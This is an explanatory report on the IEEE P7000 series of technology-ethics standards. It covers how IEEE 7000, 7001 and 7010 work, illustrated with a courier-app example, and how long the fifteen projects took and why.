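# The IEEE P7000 ethics standards: how long they took and who uses them

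## What are the P7000 standards, and what do they ask of designers?

In 2016 the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), the world's largest professional association for engineers, began the P7000 series, a set of standards projects on ethics in technology. IEEE is best known for technical standards that let devices from different makers work together, such as those behind Wi-Fi. The first fifteen P7000 projects, P7000 to P7014, deal with privacy, algorithmic bias, children's data, nudging, facial recognition and other matters where a system can work exactly as its makers intended and still do harm. The "P" marks a project whose standard is still in draft. When IEEE approves a standard, it drops the "P" and adds a year, so P7001 became IEEE 7001-2021.

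The series grew out of the IEEE Global Initiative, a programme on the ethics of autonomous and intelligent systems. IEEE announced the Initiative in April 2016 to work out which standards, certifications and codes of conduct the field needed. Its members wrote *Ethically Aligned Design*, a report on ethical principles that treats human rights as indispensable and came out in three versions between 2016 and 2019. IEEE itself says the report informed the AI principles of the OECD, the economic organisation of mostly wealthy countries (IEEE SA, *IEEE Standards Commitment to Advancing AI Governance Includes Impactful Contributions*). P7000 was the first standards project the Initiative recommended, according to IEEE Computer Society's *IEEE-CS Sponsors IEEE and IEEE-SA's New Project Defining Model Processes* (2016), and its working group planned its first meeting for September 2016.

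Principles were the easy part. Spiekermann and Winkler (2022), in *Value-based Engineering with IEEE 7000*, count over 80 institutions that have published lists of values for digital technology. They quote the ethicist Brent Mittelstadt's complaint that the hard part, turning values into practice, gets "kicked down the road like the proverbial can". The P7000 standards are an attempt at the hard part. (Sarah Spiekermann was vice-chair of the P7000 working group and Till Winkler a member. The fullest public accounts of IEEE 7001 and IEEE 7010 also come from people who wrote them.)

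### How IEEE makes a standard

Work begins when IEEE grants a project authorization, or PAR, which is formal permission to write a standard on a stated subject. The authorization expires, so a group that runs late needs an extension. A working group of volunteers, who need not belong to IEEE and are not paid by it, drafts the text. The finished draft goes to a ballot, in which a wider group of experts votes and sends comments that the working group must answer. If the IEEE Standards Board then approves the draft, IEEE publishes it weeks or months later.

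The board approved IEEE 7000 on 16 June 2021, and it was published on 15 September. Spiekermann reports in *What to Expect From IEEE 7000* (Technology and Society, 2022) that 154 experts took part at some point. Of these, 77 voted in the ballot, with an acceptance rate of 93%. The voters and the drafters overlap a good deal, with eighteen people appearing in both lists of names in the international edition, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2022).

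IEEE describes the use of its standards as "wholly voluntary". It does not test their contents itself, and it warns that following one does not amount to complying with the law. Legislators can still write a standard into regulation, and companies can adopt one as an internal rule. IEEE reviews every standard at least once every ten years. It also offers some of its AI ethics and governance standards as free downloads (IEEE SA, *IEEE Introduces New Program for Free Access to AI Ethics and Governance*).

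### IEEE 7000-2021: from a value to a design

IEEE 7000 applies to any product or service, with or without AI. Spiekermann explained in Technology and Society that the working group used "ethical" to mean that a product is compatible with the ethical values of the communities that will use it. The standard sets out steps for identifying those values and building them into the design, but it does not define a good system. It has four main processes and a fifth, transparency management, that runs alongside them. A specialist called a Value Lead guides the team. This person must understand both moral philosophy and system design, but is not "the person in charge of ethics", because the whole team and its managers share that job.

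A delivery app for bike couriers shows how the steps fit together. In *The Power of Ethics*, Bednar and Spiekermann (2023) had twelve master's students plan such an app, modeled on the delivery company Foodora. It assigns jobs to couriers, handles their contracts and pay, and updates customers on their deliveries. The example takes its setting and some of its values from the study, but the requirement, threats and safeguards below are illustrative.

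**Concept of operations and context exploration.** The team first outlines what the organisation intends the system to do, and studies where people will use it and whom it will affect. The courier app would affect couriers, customers and restaurants, as well as pedestrians whom a hurrying courier might hit.

Spiekermann and Winkler want the team to visit the place where the system will be used. They describe two groups of students who examined a location-tracking system for a fashion shop with elderly customers. One group had read a list of ethical principles beforehand and named privacy as the main issue. The other had no list, visited the shop, and identified "helpfulness", since customers were willing to share their location in return for quick service. Because the groups differed in both respects, the comparison cannot separate the effect of the list from that of the visit. It does show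 why Spiekermann and Winkler want Value Leads to keep ready-made lists away from the team at this stage. An annex to the standard nevertheless contains a catalogue of typical values, which Zimmermann, Stocker and Kapferer (2024), in *Bringing Ethical Values into Agile Software Engineering*, describe as a suggestion rather than a norm.

**Ethical values elicitation and prioritization.** The team and stakeholder representatives now ask three questions about the planned system, each drawn from a different moral theory.

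- *Utilitarianism* judges conduct by its consequences for everyone. What benefits and harms would the system bring if people used it at scale? Customers learn when dinner will arrive, and the company acquires a record of where each courier has been.
- *Virtue ethics* is about character. What would long use of the system do to the people it affects? One worry among the students was that couriers would lose "awareness and attention".
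- *Duty ethics*, which goes back to Immanuel Kant, holds that some principles bind us whatever the consequences. Which personal maxims does the team see at stake that it would want to preserve in society? An illustrative answer is that no employer should watch people outside working hours.

Using the theories together corrects for weaknesses in each. Philosophers have long objected that utilitarianism can justify a harm by pointing to a larger benefit. By that reasoning, constant tracking of couriers would be acceptable if it pleased enough customers, but the maxim rules this out. Where the local culture has its own ethical or spiritual tradition, the standard encourages designers to ask a fourth question drawn from it.

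The answers can be numerous. For a telemedicine start-up, students found 54 possible harms and 63 positive values. The team therefore sorts the answers into clusters, each with a *core value*, which is worth having for its own sake, and several *value qualities*, which describe what that value means in this setting. For example, privacy is a core value, and its qualities for a courier might be that nobody sells the location data and that the app does not record in secret. Stakeholders seldom think of everything, so the team completes each cluster from philosophical literature and the law, such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation for privacy.

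Managers and stakeholder representatives then rank the clusters under seven criteria. Among other things, they must agree that the system is good for society and avoids unnecessary harm. The organisation must not treat people merely as a means, and its leaders must be able to justify the ranking by their own personal maxims. They must also consider existing ethical guidelines. Outside expectations like these, especially laws, would push privacy back up the list in the fashion shop.

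This ranking sets the priorities in development, and a company with a finite budget will leave something out, so Spiekermann and Winkler's claim that the ranking does not treat values as trade-offs is hard to accept. Zimmermann and colleagues, who adapted the standard for software teams working in short cycles, acknowledge trade-offs more openly. Their template for a requirement ends with a line for the values that the team accepts will suffer.

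**Ethical requirements definition.** For each pair of core value and value quality, the team writes an *ethical value requirement*, an organisational or technical requirement that serves the value and is worded precisely enough to test. Spiekermann and Winkler's example for informed consent requires the information to be instantly accessible and comprehensible to laypeople. For the couriers, a requirement might read, "Dispatchers and customers can see a courier's position only between acceptance of an order and hand-over, and the company deletes the route within 24 hours." Some requirements call for a management policy instead of software, such as a rule that managers may not use location records to discipline couriers.

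In **ethical risk-based design**, the team next looks for *threats*, meaning anything that could keep a requirement from being met, and answers each with a *control*, which becomes a technical requirement of the system. For example, a courier's phone might keep sending its position after the delivery. In response, the app could switch off location sharing at hand-over, and the company's server could reject any position without an open order number. A dispatcher might copy routes before the deletion date, so the system limits and logs access to them. Where a particularly critical value such as health is at stake, or a regulator demands it, the team also estimates the likelihood and damage of each threat, chooses controls to match, and records the remaining risk. The analysis must include suppliers, because a mapping service that receives the couriers' positions could undo these controls.

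**Transparency management** runs throughout the project. The team keeps a *Value Register*, a numbered record of the chain from each value to the technical features that support it. In the courier case, an auditor could trace the server's check on order numbers back to the 24-hour requirement, and from there to privacy. The register also records why the team decided against a feature. After launch, the team can use the register for monitoring. If couriers still feel watched, the team writes a new requirement and repeats the risk analysis.

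Zimmermann and colleagues compared the five processes with common agile software practice and found no direct counterpart for context exploration or transparency management. Values elicitation and requirements definition closely resemble the "user story", a short statement of what a user wants and why.

### IEEE 7001-2021: levels of transparency

Under IEEE 7000, each team writes its own thresholds, while IEEE 7001 supplies them for a single value, transparency. *IEEE Standard for Transparency of Autonomous Systems* (Winfield, Watson and colleagues, 2022) describes its content as "measurable, testable levels of transparency". The public explanation of those levels is in *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021), which set out the draft in July 2021, before the board approved the standard that December. Details may have changed in between, although the draft's definition of transparency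 matches the one that *A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (2022) quotes from the published text.

By that definition, transparency is the transfer of information from a system or its designers to a stakeholder. The information must be honest, relevant to the causes of an action or decision, and in a form meaningful to that stakeholder. A language model can now produce a fluent reason for almost anything it does, but the reason doesn't meet the definition unless it reflects the actual cause.

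The working group concluded that no single measure of transparency would serve everyone, and distinguished five groups of stakeholders: users, the general public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. Each has its own scale from 0 (none) to 5. Every level describes a property that an assessor can find to be either present or absent. Level 1 is roughly what a well-designed system already has or could easily add, and the higher levels deliberately go beyond ordinary practice. Winfield and colleagues published shortened versions of two of the scales, as they apply to robots:

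| Level | Users | Accident investigators |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A manual on how the robot behaves in different circumstances | A device that records the scene around the robot before and during an accident |
| 2 | The manual as an interactive visualisation or simulation | A time-stamped log of sensor readings, commands and movements |
| 3 | A function that answers "why did you just do that?" | The log in an open or industry format, with the robot's high-level decisions |
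| 4 | A function that answers "what would you do if …?" | The reasons for those decisions as well |
| 5 | No definition | Tools with which investigators can visualise the log |

Each of the investigators' levels builds on the one before it, but the users' levels are independent, so a designer may offer the simulation without the manual. For the public, level 1 requires that a machine identify itself as a machine, and level 2 adds information about the data it collects. At the lowest level, certifiers receive documents that show how the maker tested the system, and at higher levels they may receive the source code. Lawyers receive evidence of quality management at the lowest level, then an ethical risk assessment, and finally complete audit trails.

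An engineer can apply the scales to a finished product in a *system transparency assessment* or to a planned one in a *system transparency specification*. Winfield and colleagues illustrate both with invented products. RoboTED, a talking teddy bear with cameras for eyes, reaches levels 1 and 2 for users because it comes with a manual for parents and an online visual guide. It reaches level 1 for the public because it announces that it is a robot when it wakes, and level 2 for the other three groups. The example specification is for a hospital vacuum cleaner, and in it the maker also has to justify the levels it leaves out. The maker omits the "why" function, for instance, because a machine with a handful of behaviours can signal them with lights and sounds.

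Compliance is easy because a system only has to reach level 1 for one group. For a robot, a decent manual can be enough. Winfield and colleagues themselves write that it is misleading to say only that a system complies, and they want makers to report the level for each group.

They also concede that transparency can conflict with other values, particularly privacy and security. For example, if the courier app assigns jobs automatically, it would seem to meet the standard's broad definition of an autonomous system. An investigator looking into a crash would want the route data that the illustrative privacy requirement deletes after 24 hours. The scales don't specify whether transparency or privacy should take priority.

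### IEEE 7010-2020: indicators of wellbeing

IEEE 7010 is for checking whether a system leaves people worse off, which can happen even if it respects their privacy and is transparent about how it works. Schiff, Ayesh and colleagues (2020) describe it in *IEEE 7010* as a method for measuring how an AI system affects its users and, indirectly, other people. They divide wellbeing into twelve domains: affect (people's feelings), community, culture, education, economy, environment, human settlements, health, government (which includes human rights), psychological wellbeing, satisfaction with life, and work.

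Each domain has sample *indicators*, which the working group took from established research on wellbeing. Organisations can use them to measure a broad concern. *Principles to Practices for Responsible AI* (2020) gives the example of a developer who identifies the environment as a concern and increased air pollution as the specific impact to watch.

The method itself is a *wellbeing impact assessment* with five activities:

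1. The organisation asks what the system is, what need it meets, who will use it (on purpose or otherwise), whom else it may affect, and which good and bad effects are likely. It then puts similar questions to users and other stakeholders in interviews or focus groups.
2. From the answers it builds a dashboard of indicators. For each one it notes the source, the domain, the reason for the choice and any changes it has made. Changes are often necessary, since many wellbeing statistics describe whole nations and a product may touch a few thousand people.
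3. It plans and collects data, starting with a baseline. The data should cover users, other stakeholders and a statistically similar population for comparison.
4. It looks for changes over time and between groups, and uses them to improve the system.
5. It repeats the exercise, refining the indicators and the data collection as it learns.

For the courier company, a dashboard might, for example, list injury rates under health, income under economy and contact with colleagues under community. The third and fourth activities are harder. If couriers turn out lonelier than other people their age, the app may be the cause, or the job may attract people who prefer to work alone. Schiff and colleagues admit that it is hard to tie a change in wellbeing to one product, but argue that this is a reason to improve the assessment rather than abandon it. An employer that surveys its couriers about their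 mental health also creates a new privacy problem. IEEE 7010 refers to data protection rules but is not itself a data protection standard.

IEEE 7010 is a recommended practice. A full standard, such as IEEE 7000 or IEEE 7001, states what users must do to comply, a recommended practice states what they should do, and a guide states what they can do. Schiff and colleagues say IEEE 7010 is a recommended practice because too little was known about AI's effects on wellbeing, or about how to measure them inside an organisation, to justify strict requirements.

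### What remains for the designer to decide

IEEE 7000 sets out a process in which a team must consult, rank, write down and trace. Two delivery companies could follow every step carefully and still disagree about how long to keep a record of a courier's route. IEEE 7001 defines levels, so that "level 3 for accident investigators" means the same thing from any maker. Designers have to work out which level a given product needs, and Winfield and colleagues refer them to an ethical risk assessment under BS 8611, a British guide to the ethical design of robots. They also leave the engineering to the designers. IEEE 7010 sets the domains and the order of the work, and each organisation selects from the indicators it offers. It has no pass mark, and the organisation decides what to do about a bad result.

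## How long did the standards take, and how many were finished?

By September 2026, IEEE had turned ten of the fifteen projects into standards. Three were still open, and two, P7006 and P7013, had not produced a standard and were no longer in IEEE's portfolio of AI standards. The finished standards typically took five years from project authorization to board approval.

The dates below come mainly from IEEE's page for each project. "Years" means the time from authorization to board approval. IEEE published each standard 39 to 91 days after approval. The original authorization date is missing for four projects, so the table gives an estimate, marked "est."

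| Project | Subject | Authorized | Board approval | Published | Years | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P7000 | Ethical values in system design | 30 Jun 2016 | 16 Jun 2021 | 15 Sep 2021 | 5.0 | IEEE 7000-2021 |
| P7001 | Transparency | 7 Dec 2016 | 8 Dec 2021 | 4 Mar 2022 | 5.0 | IEEE 7001-2021 |
| P7002 | Data privacy | 7 Dec 2016 | 9 Feb 2022 | 19 Apr 2022 | 5.2 | IEEE 7002-2022 |
| P7003 | Algorithmic bias | Dec 2016 to Mar 2017 (est.) | 11 Dec 2024 | 24 Jan 2025 | 7.7 to 8.0 (est.) | IEEE 7003-2024 |
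| P7004 | Child and student data | Dec 2016 to Mar 2017 (est.) | – | – | about 9 so far | Open in March 2026 |
| P7005 | Employers' handling of staff data | 23 Mar 2017 | 23 Sep 2021 | 19 Nov 2021 | 4.5 | IEEE 7005-2021 |
| P7006 | Personal AI agents | 23 Mar 2017 | – | – | – | No longer in the portfolio |
| P7007 | Ontologies (formal vocabularies) for ethical robotics | 18 May 2017 | 23 Sep 2021 | 12 Nov 2021 | 4.4 | IEEE 7007-2021 |
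| P7008 | Nudging by machines | 15 Jun 2017 | – | – | over 9 so far | Open in August 2026 |
| P7009 | Fail-safe design | 15 Jun 2017 | 20 May 2024 | 5 Jul 2024 | 6.9 | IEEE 7009-2024 |
| P7010 | Wellbeing | Jun to Dec 2017 (est.) | 5 Mar 2020 | 1 May 2020 | 2.2 to 2.7 (est.) | IEEE 7010-2020 |
| P7011 | Trustworthiness of news sources | 6 Dec 2017 | – | – | over 8 so far | Open in July 2026 |
| P7012 | Machine-readable privacy terms | 6 Dec 2017 | 4 Nov 2025 | 20 Jan 2026 | 7.9 | IEEE 7012-2025 |
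| P7013 | Facial analysis | Dec 2017 to Jun 2019 (est.) | – | – | – | Working group dissolved in December 2019 |
| P7014 | Emulated empathy | 13 Jun 2019 | 20 May 2024 | 28 Jun 2024 | 4.9 | IEEE 7014-2024 |

The estimated starting dates are based on the project numbers. Of the eleven projects with known starting dates, none started before a lower-numbered one. P7003 should therefore have started between December 2016, when IEEE authorized P7002, and March 2017, when it authorized P7005.

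IEEE seems to replace the original date when it changes an authorization, which can make the work look much quicker than it was. Its page for 7003, the bias standard, gives 21 September 2023, the day the board approved a modified authorization. If work had started then, the standard would have taken only fifteen months. The page for 7010 gives 7 November 2019, four months before board approval. The working group probably needed a new authorization because it was changing the document to a weaker type. In the draft history of IEEE's *Recommended Practice for Assessing the Impact of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems* (2020), the October 2019 draft is a "standard" and the January 2020 draft is a "recommended practice".

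The eight standards with a known start took a median of 5.0 years, ranging from 4.4 years (IEEE 7007) to 7.9 (IEEE 7012). Six of the eight took between 4.4 and 5.2 years. Including the two standards with estimated times doesn't change the median but widens the range, since the wellbeing standard took only about two and a half years and the bias standard nearly eight.

The median for finished standards understates how long the projects take, because it omits those that have taken longest or failed. If the five projects without a standard are counted as slower than the other ten, the median for all fifteen rises to 6.9 years, the time IEEE 7009 took.

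The approvals also came in bursts. The board approved 7010 in March 2020 and five more standards between June 2021 and February 2022. It then approved no others for more than two years, until it passed 7009 and 7014 on the same day in May 2024.

### The five projects without a standard

**P7013 (facial analysis)** was the first to fail. According to IEEE's *Inclusion and Application Standards for Automated Facial Analysis Technology*, it would have given auditors definitions for judging the diversity of face data, set rules for reporting accuracy, and rated the contexts in which nobody should use the technology. There was demand for such a standard. Biometric Update's September 2019 trade report *IEEE takes on biometric standards for facial recognition to avoid social harms* says that officials in Somerville and Oakland had cited the lack of technical standards as a reason for banning facial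 recognition.

Three months later, on 19 December 2019, the committee that supervised the group dissolved it. The committee had already given its own chair the task of reviving the group. Seven of the committee's twelve members attended the meeting, where they discussed the group's leadership and its chances of making progress soon. No one objected to dissolving it or abstained. According to the IEEE minutes, the members still wanted the work to proceed. They planned to review the authorization, which might need to be withdrawn or reworded, and to look for contacts among developers of facial recognition.

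A different IEEE committee later produced a face recognition standard, 2945-2023. IEEE's summary of the standard covers architecture, functions, performance and security, but includes nothing like P7013's rating of contexts where the technology should not be used.

**P7006 (personal AI agents)** was the most futuristic of the fifteen. It concerned an AI that would know a person's own rules about their data and negotiate with other machines on that person's behalf. In the authorization form, IEEE's *Standard for Personal Data Artificial Intelligence (AI) Agent* (2017), the organisers optimistically expected about 35 active participants, a draft ready for ballot by December 2017 (nine months after authorization), and a finished text by August 2018. The authorization was due to expire on 31 December 2021. The project no longer appears in the portfolio, so IEEE probably let it lapse or withdrew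 it. Part of the idea survives in IEEE 7012, under which a person, or software acting for them, presents a website with privacy terms from a list of standard agreements and the website accepts one.

**P7004**, the *Standard for Child and Student Data Governance*, has an authorization date of 3 June 2020, but IEEE was already listing the project by 2018, and its number suggests that it began in early 2017. The 2020 date therefore probably marks a renewal or a modification, as with 7003 and 7010. In September 2023 the board extended the project to the end of 2025. IEEE did not include it in the December 2025 extensions, yet its page still described it as active in March 2026. Either IEEE had granted another extension earlier in 2025 or it had not yet closed the project. IEEE did finish a related standard, 2089-2021, on making digital services suitable for children.

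**P7008 (nudging)** may be nearly finished. IEEE's *Draft Standard for Ethically Driven Nudging for Robotic, Intelligent and Autonomous Systems* covers systems that "adaptively influence behavior by subtle means". An organisation would have to follow set design and monitoring processes and produce documents showing that it had tried to prevent harm. In December 2025 IEEE extended the project by a year, to 31 December 2026. The standard is not among the approvals IEEE announced for May and early June 2026, or for the period up to 17 September. If the board does not approve it by the end of December, the project would need another extension, nine and a half years after it began.

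**P7011 (news sources)** was meant to rate the factual accuracy of online news and give each publisher a scorecard. IEEE authorized it in December 2017. IEEE's *Process of Identifying and Rating the Trustworthiness of News Sources* lists only seven members of the group. By July 2021 the members were planning to cover only part of the authorized subject, and they asked the supervising committee for advice. The committee did not object to the narrower plan. It told them that they could request one or two more years, but that IEEE would look for a "credible plan" and a draft that was 80% complete, and that they should allow time for the ballot (IEEE notes of the meeting).

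The group must have obtained more time, because the project was still open five years later. IEEE's *PARs Under Development*, a committee list from July 2026, shows the project with an acting chair. The list also includes a newer project, P7020, on transparency, accuracy and source integrity in media, so IEEE now has two groups working on closely related questions.

### Were they slow?

IEEE's own deadline is the obvious yardstick. A project authorization normally lasts until the end of the fourth calendar year after the one in which IEEE grants it. The 2017 forms for P7006 and for P7009 (IEEE's *Standard for Fail-Safe Design of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Systems* (2017)) both have an expiry date of 31 December 2021, and the projects that IEEE authorized in December 2025 run until December 2029. If the same rule applied throughout the series, the ten finished standards compare with their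 original deadlines as follows:

| Result | Standards |
|---|---|
| Within the original term | 7005, 7007, 7010 |
| Less than six months late | 7000, 7014 |
| About a year late | 7001, 7002 |
| More than two years late | 7009 |
| Three to four years late | 7003, 7012 |

The late projects needed extensions to continue. At a single meeting in September 2023, IEEE's Standards Board extended P7003, P7004, P7009, P7012 and P7014. P7012 received time only until the end of 2024, so it must have needed at least one more extension before its approval in November 2025. P7003 was so close to its new deadline that on 11 December 2024 the board gave it another year as a precaution, according to IEEE's minutes, and approved the finished standard the same day.

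But extensions are common at IEEE. P7008 received its latest one in December 2025, along with 59 other projects, many of them on batteries, transformers and power lines. The Wi-Fi amendment 802.11be, which a large industry backs, also received an extension at the September 2023 meeting. Repeated extensions are common too. P2805.3, a set of protocols for machine learning on networked devices, received extensions in 2023 and 2025 before the board approved it in 2026.

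Many IEEE projects also end without producing a standard. In December 2024 the board administratively withdrew 39 projects, on subjects from smart cities to odour monitoring, none of them from this series. These lists do not show what share of all IEEE projects run late or fail, because they leave out the ones that finish on time. They do show that dozens of ordinary engineering groups ask for extensions at each meeting, so a P7000 group's request for two more years was not unusual.

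IEEE can work faster. The face recognition standard took 2.2 years from authorization to approval. IEEE 7014.1, a recommended practice on AI companions and other products sold as empathic partners, took 1.9 years, from March 2024 to February 2026. Comparing either with the first P7000 standards isn't entirely fair, because the first P7000 groups had to decide what an ethics standard should contain at all. IEEE 7014.1 extends a standard that was already in draft when work began, and the face recognition standard sets technical requirements for a mature product.

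The organisers had expected P7006, at least, to go much faster. They forecast 17 months from authorization to a finished text, which would have been demanding for any IEEE standard, since the form gives six months as the usual minimum between the start of the first ballot and submission for final approval. No project in the series came near that pace, and even the wellbeing document took more than two years.

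It is therefore fair to call 7003, 7009 and 7012 slow, along with the three projects that are still open. Six of the other finished standards came within about a year of their original deadlines, and the wellbeing standard was nearly two years early. Five years was still a long wait for someone who needed guidance on a fast-changing technology. A company that wanted to apply IEEE's bias standard when the series was new would have had to wait until January 2025 for the published version.

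### A series that kept growing

IEEE kept starting new projects despite the delays. It published 7014.1 in June 2026, and by September the board had also approved 7015-2026, on data and AI literacy. The working group behind 7007 is writing an offshoot, P7007.1, on risks in AI systems, and the group behind 7009 received authorization for a follow-up, P7009.1, in November 2024 (IEEE). In July 2026 the committee responsible for P7011 had twelve further projects, numbered between P7016 and P7030. Their subjects include the metaverse, climate projections, forensic technology and the use of AI agents in companies.

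## Why did the work take so long, according to those who did it?

People who worked on the standards mostly blame the subject matter. Engineers, lawyers and philosophers had to agree on what words such as "value" meant before they could write requirements about them. Their meeting minutes also show more ordinary causes: volunteers dropped out, some chapters had no author, and one group spent months on copyright problems.

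IEEE 7000 took 5.0 years, the median for finished standards in the series, and has the most detailed history. Much of that history comes from Sarah Spiekermann, the vice-chair, who also helped start the project.

### The making of IEEE 7000

In *Technology and Society*, Spiekermann divides the work into three phases. The group started in 2016 from her textbook *Ethical IT Innovation*, which drew on value sensitive design (an older method for bringing human values into technology), participatory design and risk assessment. Members answered two surveys about their expectations for the standard and consulted experts and industry. They decided against making the standard mainly about AI or ethical algorithms, which would have narrowed its purpose considerably. They also wanted it to fit existing engineering practice, so they took ISO/IEC/IEEE 15288, an established standard on system life cycles,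 as their first guide. Spiekermann wrote the first draft in the summer of 2017, about a year after authorization.

Four subgroups then refined it. One dealt with the order of the processes, and had to reconcile a thorough investigation of values with agile development. Another looked at how an organisation can keep control of data when its system is connected to many others. A third worked on the risk analysis that turns values into system requirements, and the fourth on the ethical foundations. The members also had to put moral philosophy into words that engineers could use, and they wondered whether an engineer should have to understand a term like "personal maxims". They produced a new draft in 2018, which researchers tested in case studies.

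The group then spent two years revising the draft. It replied to over a thousand comments from three ballots, and the board approved the seventh draft in June 2021. Revising and voting therefore took at least as long as drafting.

Other sources support parts of this account. According to the minutes of the IEEE P7003 Working Group (2020), which was writing the bias standard, a P7000 ballot closed on 6 May 2020, so approval came more than thirteen months after that vote. Ruth Lewis helped to resolve the comments, and a profile of her by a digital innovation festival in the Australian state of Victoria (DIF, 2021) also mentions over a thousand of them and "many rounds of voting". Lewis said people could simply observe or "jump in and spend hours working on it". The profile gives the total time as nearly six years, which fits the official dates only if it includes preparations before the authorization.

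Only 34 of the 154 participants belonged to the working group. Approval was 93%, far above the 75% that IEEE requires, so winning the vote was evidently easier than dealing with the comments.

### Arguments about ethics

Spiekermann remembers "endless and fierce discussions" in the P7000 group. Members argued about what "design" means, whether an ethical system should have "zero fault tolerance", and how values, which nobody can see, end up in a system. Some questioned whether a company's pursuit of profit could be compatible with ethics. Human rights were also difficult, because the group was writing for the whole world, which does not share them equally. But the members wanted to avoid ethical relativism, the view that right and wrong depend entirely on one's culture.

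The group also spent time on a more practical difficulty, which they called "the two-domain problem". Managers plan new products in one process and engineers build them in another, so an ethical concern raised during planning may never become a requirement for the engineers. Many members said that engineers had too little time or freedom to work on values. The group wanted a single product plan that contained both the functions and the ethical requirements. This problem could arise with any standard for system development, unlike the question of what a value is, which few engineering groups have to decide.

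Spiekermann has called leading and completing the project "one of the most painful and difficult endeavors of my life". She is proud of the result and believes companies would build much better systems if they used even parts of it. She also says the members did not all agree on every decision, and she departs from the standard where she thinks its advice or definitions fall short.

Her description of the quarrels is one person's memory, and she was hardly a neutral observer, since the group started from her textbook and she wrote the first draft. She does not say how much time any of the arguments took, so attributing a particular share of the five years to philosophy would be a mistake.

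The group behind P7014, the standard on emulated empathy (technology that detects or responds to people's emotions), described similar problems while it was still drafting. In *Emulated Empathy and Ethics in Action* (2021), published by IEEE's Society on Social Implications of Technology, twelve contributors call standards development "a messy process" and offer ten lessons from their first two years. The group had 28 voting members in different places and time zones, and even basic definitions caused trouble, so it was compiling its own dictionary. Members without a technical background had to learn what working with the technology involves, and technical members found that there are many approaches to ethics.

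Members also disagreed about ethics itself. Some believed the group would find universal ethical answers if it stated the problems clearly enough, while others thought ethics depended on the local or social setting. The group had not reconciled these views by May 2021. Most members agreed that they should not prescribe one set of ethics as correct in all circumstances, but they worried that a standard too open to interpretation would "lack teeth" or help companies with "ethical whitewashing". They compromised by combining firm guidance with tools for self-assessment. Despite the philosophical disagreement, the group still finished the standard in 4.9 years, close to the median.

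A disagreement about scope did more damage to P7013, the project on facial analysis. The chair, vice-chair and secretary resigned over it, according to the IEEE SSIT Standards Committee's *IEEE SSIT SC Meeting 12 Minutes 21 November 2019* (2019). The committee, which supervised P7011 to P7014, dissolved the P7013 group a month later.

### Missing authors, new chairs and copyright

The people writing the bias standard expected to finish much sooner. Koene, Dowthwaite and Seth (2018), in *IEEE P7003 Standard for Algorithmic Bias Considerations*, wrote that IEEE publishes a standard about two and a half to three years after it is proposed. (Ansgar Koene chaired the group and Liz Dowthwaite was its secretary.) Their standard took nearly eight years just to reach approval.

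The bias standard started slowly partly because of its breadth. Its 78 participants included computer scientists, engineers, lawyers, policy specialists and a few people from the arts. They spent the first eight months recruiting members and discussing in monthly calls what the standard might contain. They planned chapters on the law, psychology and cultural context of bias so that designers would understand the ethical issues and not just complete a checklist. Koene and colleagues acknowledged that such chapters might look unusual in an industry standard.

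In January 2018 the group asked every member to take responsibility for part of the text, with at least two people on each section. This did not work well. The May 2020 meeting had too few members present to make formal decisions. Of the fourteen topics on the agenda, five had no update, one had made no progress, and two lacked a leader or a team. Work on identifying stakeholders was "quite slow going" because of the range of opinions, and the members writing the taxonomy of bias disagreed about some definitions.

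Two months later, the IEEE P7003 Working Group's *20200702 P7003 Draft Minutes* (2020) again list sections that needed new leaders. The group dropped one section because others already covered its contents. Its minutes of 6 January 2022 show that it was still reviewing the structure of its main draft. Gerlinde Weger replaced Koene as chair at some point after May 2020, and IEEE's page for the finished standard names her as chair.

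P7012, on machine-readable privacy terms, has an even clearer record of missed targets:

- In November 2019 the SSIT committee expected a working draft in early 2020.
- In April 2021 the group preferred to narrow its focus and finish "in a few months", according to the SSIT Standards Committee's notes of 15 April 2021. By August it had decided to ask for an extension.
- In December 2022 Lisa LeVasseur, then the chair, said that the group should finalise the draft in January, as the SSIT Standards Committee's minutes of 15 December 2022 report.
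- In May 2023 a new chair, Doc Searls, said that the project would need another extension (SSIT Standards Committee's minutes of 18 May 2023).
- The next goal was a ballot by March 2024 (SSIT Standards Committee's minutes of 21 December 2023).

The ballot came about a year later than that. The group had to deal with possible copyright infringement in September 2024 and still needed permissions in October (SSIT Standards Committee minutes, 19 September and 17 October 2024). The draft had completed its first ballot by 17 April 2025 (SSIT Standards Committee minutes of that date). Approval followed within seven months, so most of the delay came before the ballot.

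In April 2021 the group said that it had a large amount of material from many different uses, and that people's legal and cultural views of privacy varied outside Silicon Valley. It also had no members with a legal background, although the standard was about contracts. According to the SSIT Standards Committee's minutes of 19 August 2021, David Reed, reporting for the group, said that the technology had changed so much since the start that the standard had very little chance of adoption. He said it was ahead of the market, and that a different privacy tool, Global Privacy Control, was already in development.

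Nine months later, a draft report on the group's grant-funded work questioned whether the standard was needed. It cited "extremely high barriers" to individual privacy contracts in current law and technology, according to the SSIT Standards Committee's minutes of 19 May 2022. The group had been at work for more than four years by then. It probably caused some of its own delay, because the longer it spent drafting, the more the world changed and the more it had to reconsider.

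Searls tells a more triumphant story, presenting the standard as the result of a campaign that he traces in *A New Era Begins* (2025) to *The Cluetrain Manifesto* of 1999. He writes in ProjectVRM's *Digital Omnibus Article 88b needs to be about contract, not just consent* that IEEE approached the nonprofit Customer Commons in 2017 and offered to host the work. He counts nine years from then to publication, although it was just over eight by IEEE's own dates. He writes more about the advertising industry's hostility to privacy than about the drafting, so the minutes are better evidence of what delayed the group.

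### IEEE's own explanation

By 2021 the SSIT committee wanted to make ethics standards easier to develop. That April its chair, Lewis, and vice-chair, LeVasseur, agreed to update a paper on developing them, with a checklist for new projects, in time for an October launch. By May 2022 the plan had become a "best practice guide", and Lewis had submitted a formal application for it.

"Developing ethical standards is really hard", she wrote, and much harder than developing an ordinary technical standard. She pointed to the participants' different values and backgrounds and to uncertainty about what a standard should achieve. Ethics standards also have to consider a wider context and need a different way to test whether a product meets them. Lewis said that committee members spent a "disproportionate amount of time" coaching the chairs of working groups. Each group was also defining its own terms,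 and the SSIT Standards Committee's minutes of 21 April 2022 mention concern that the definitions would be inconsistent. The committee later passed that problem to the people who would write the guide.

Lewis knew the projects well, but she was also arguing for a new activity, and the application contains no figures on coaching time or comparisons with other committees. IEEE SA's public *Best Practice Guide to Developing Ethically Aligned Standards* is slightly more cautious, describing such standards as harder "in some senses".

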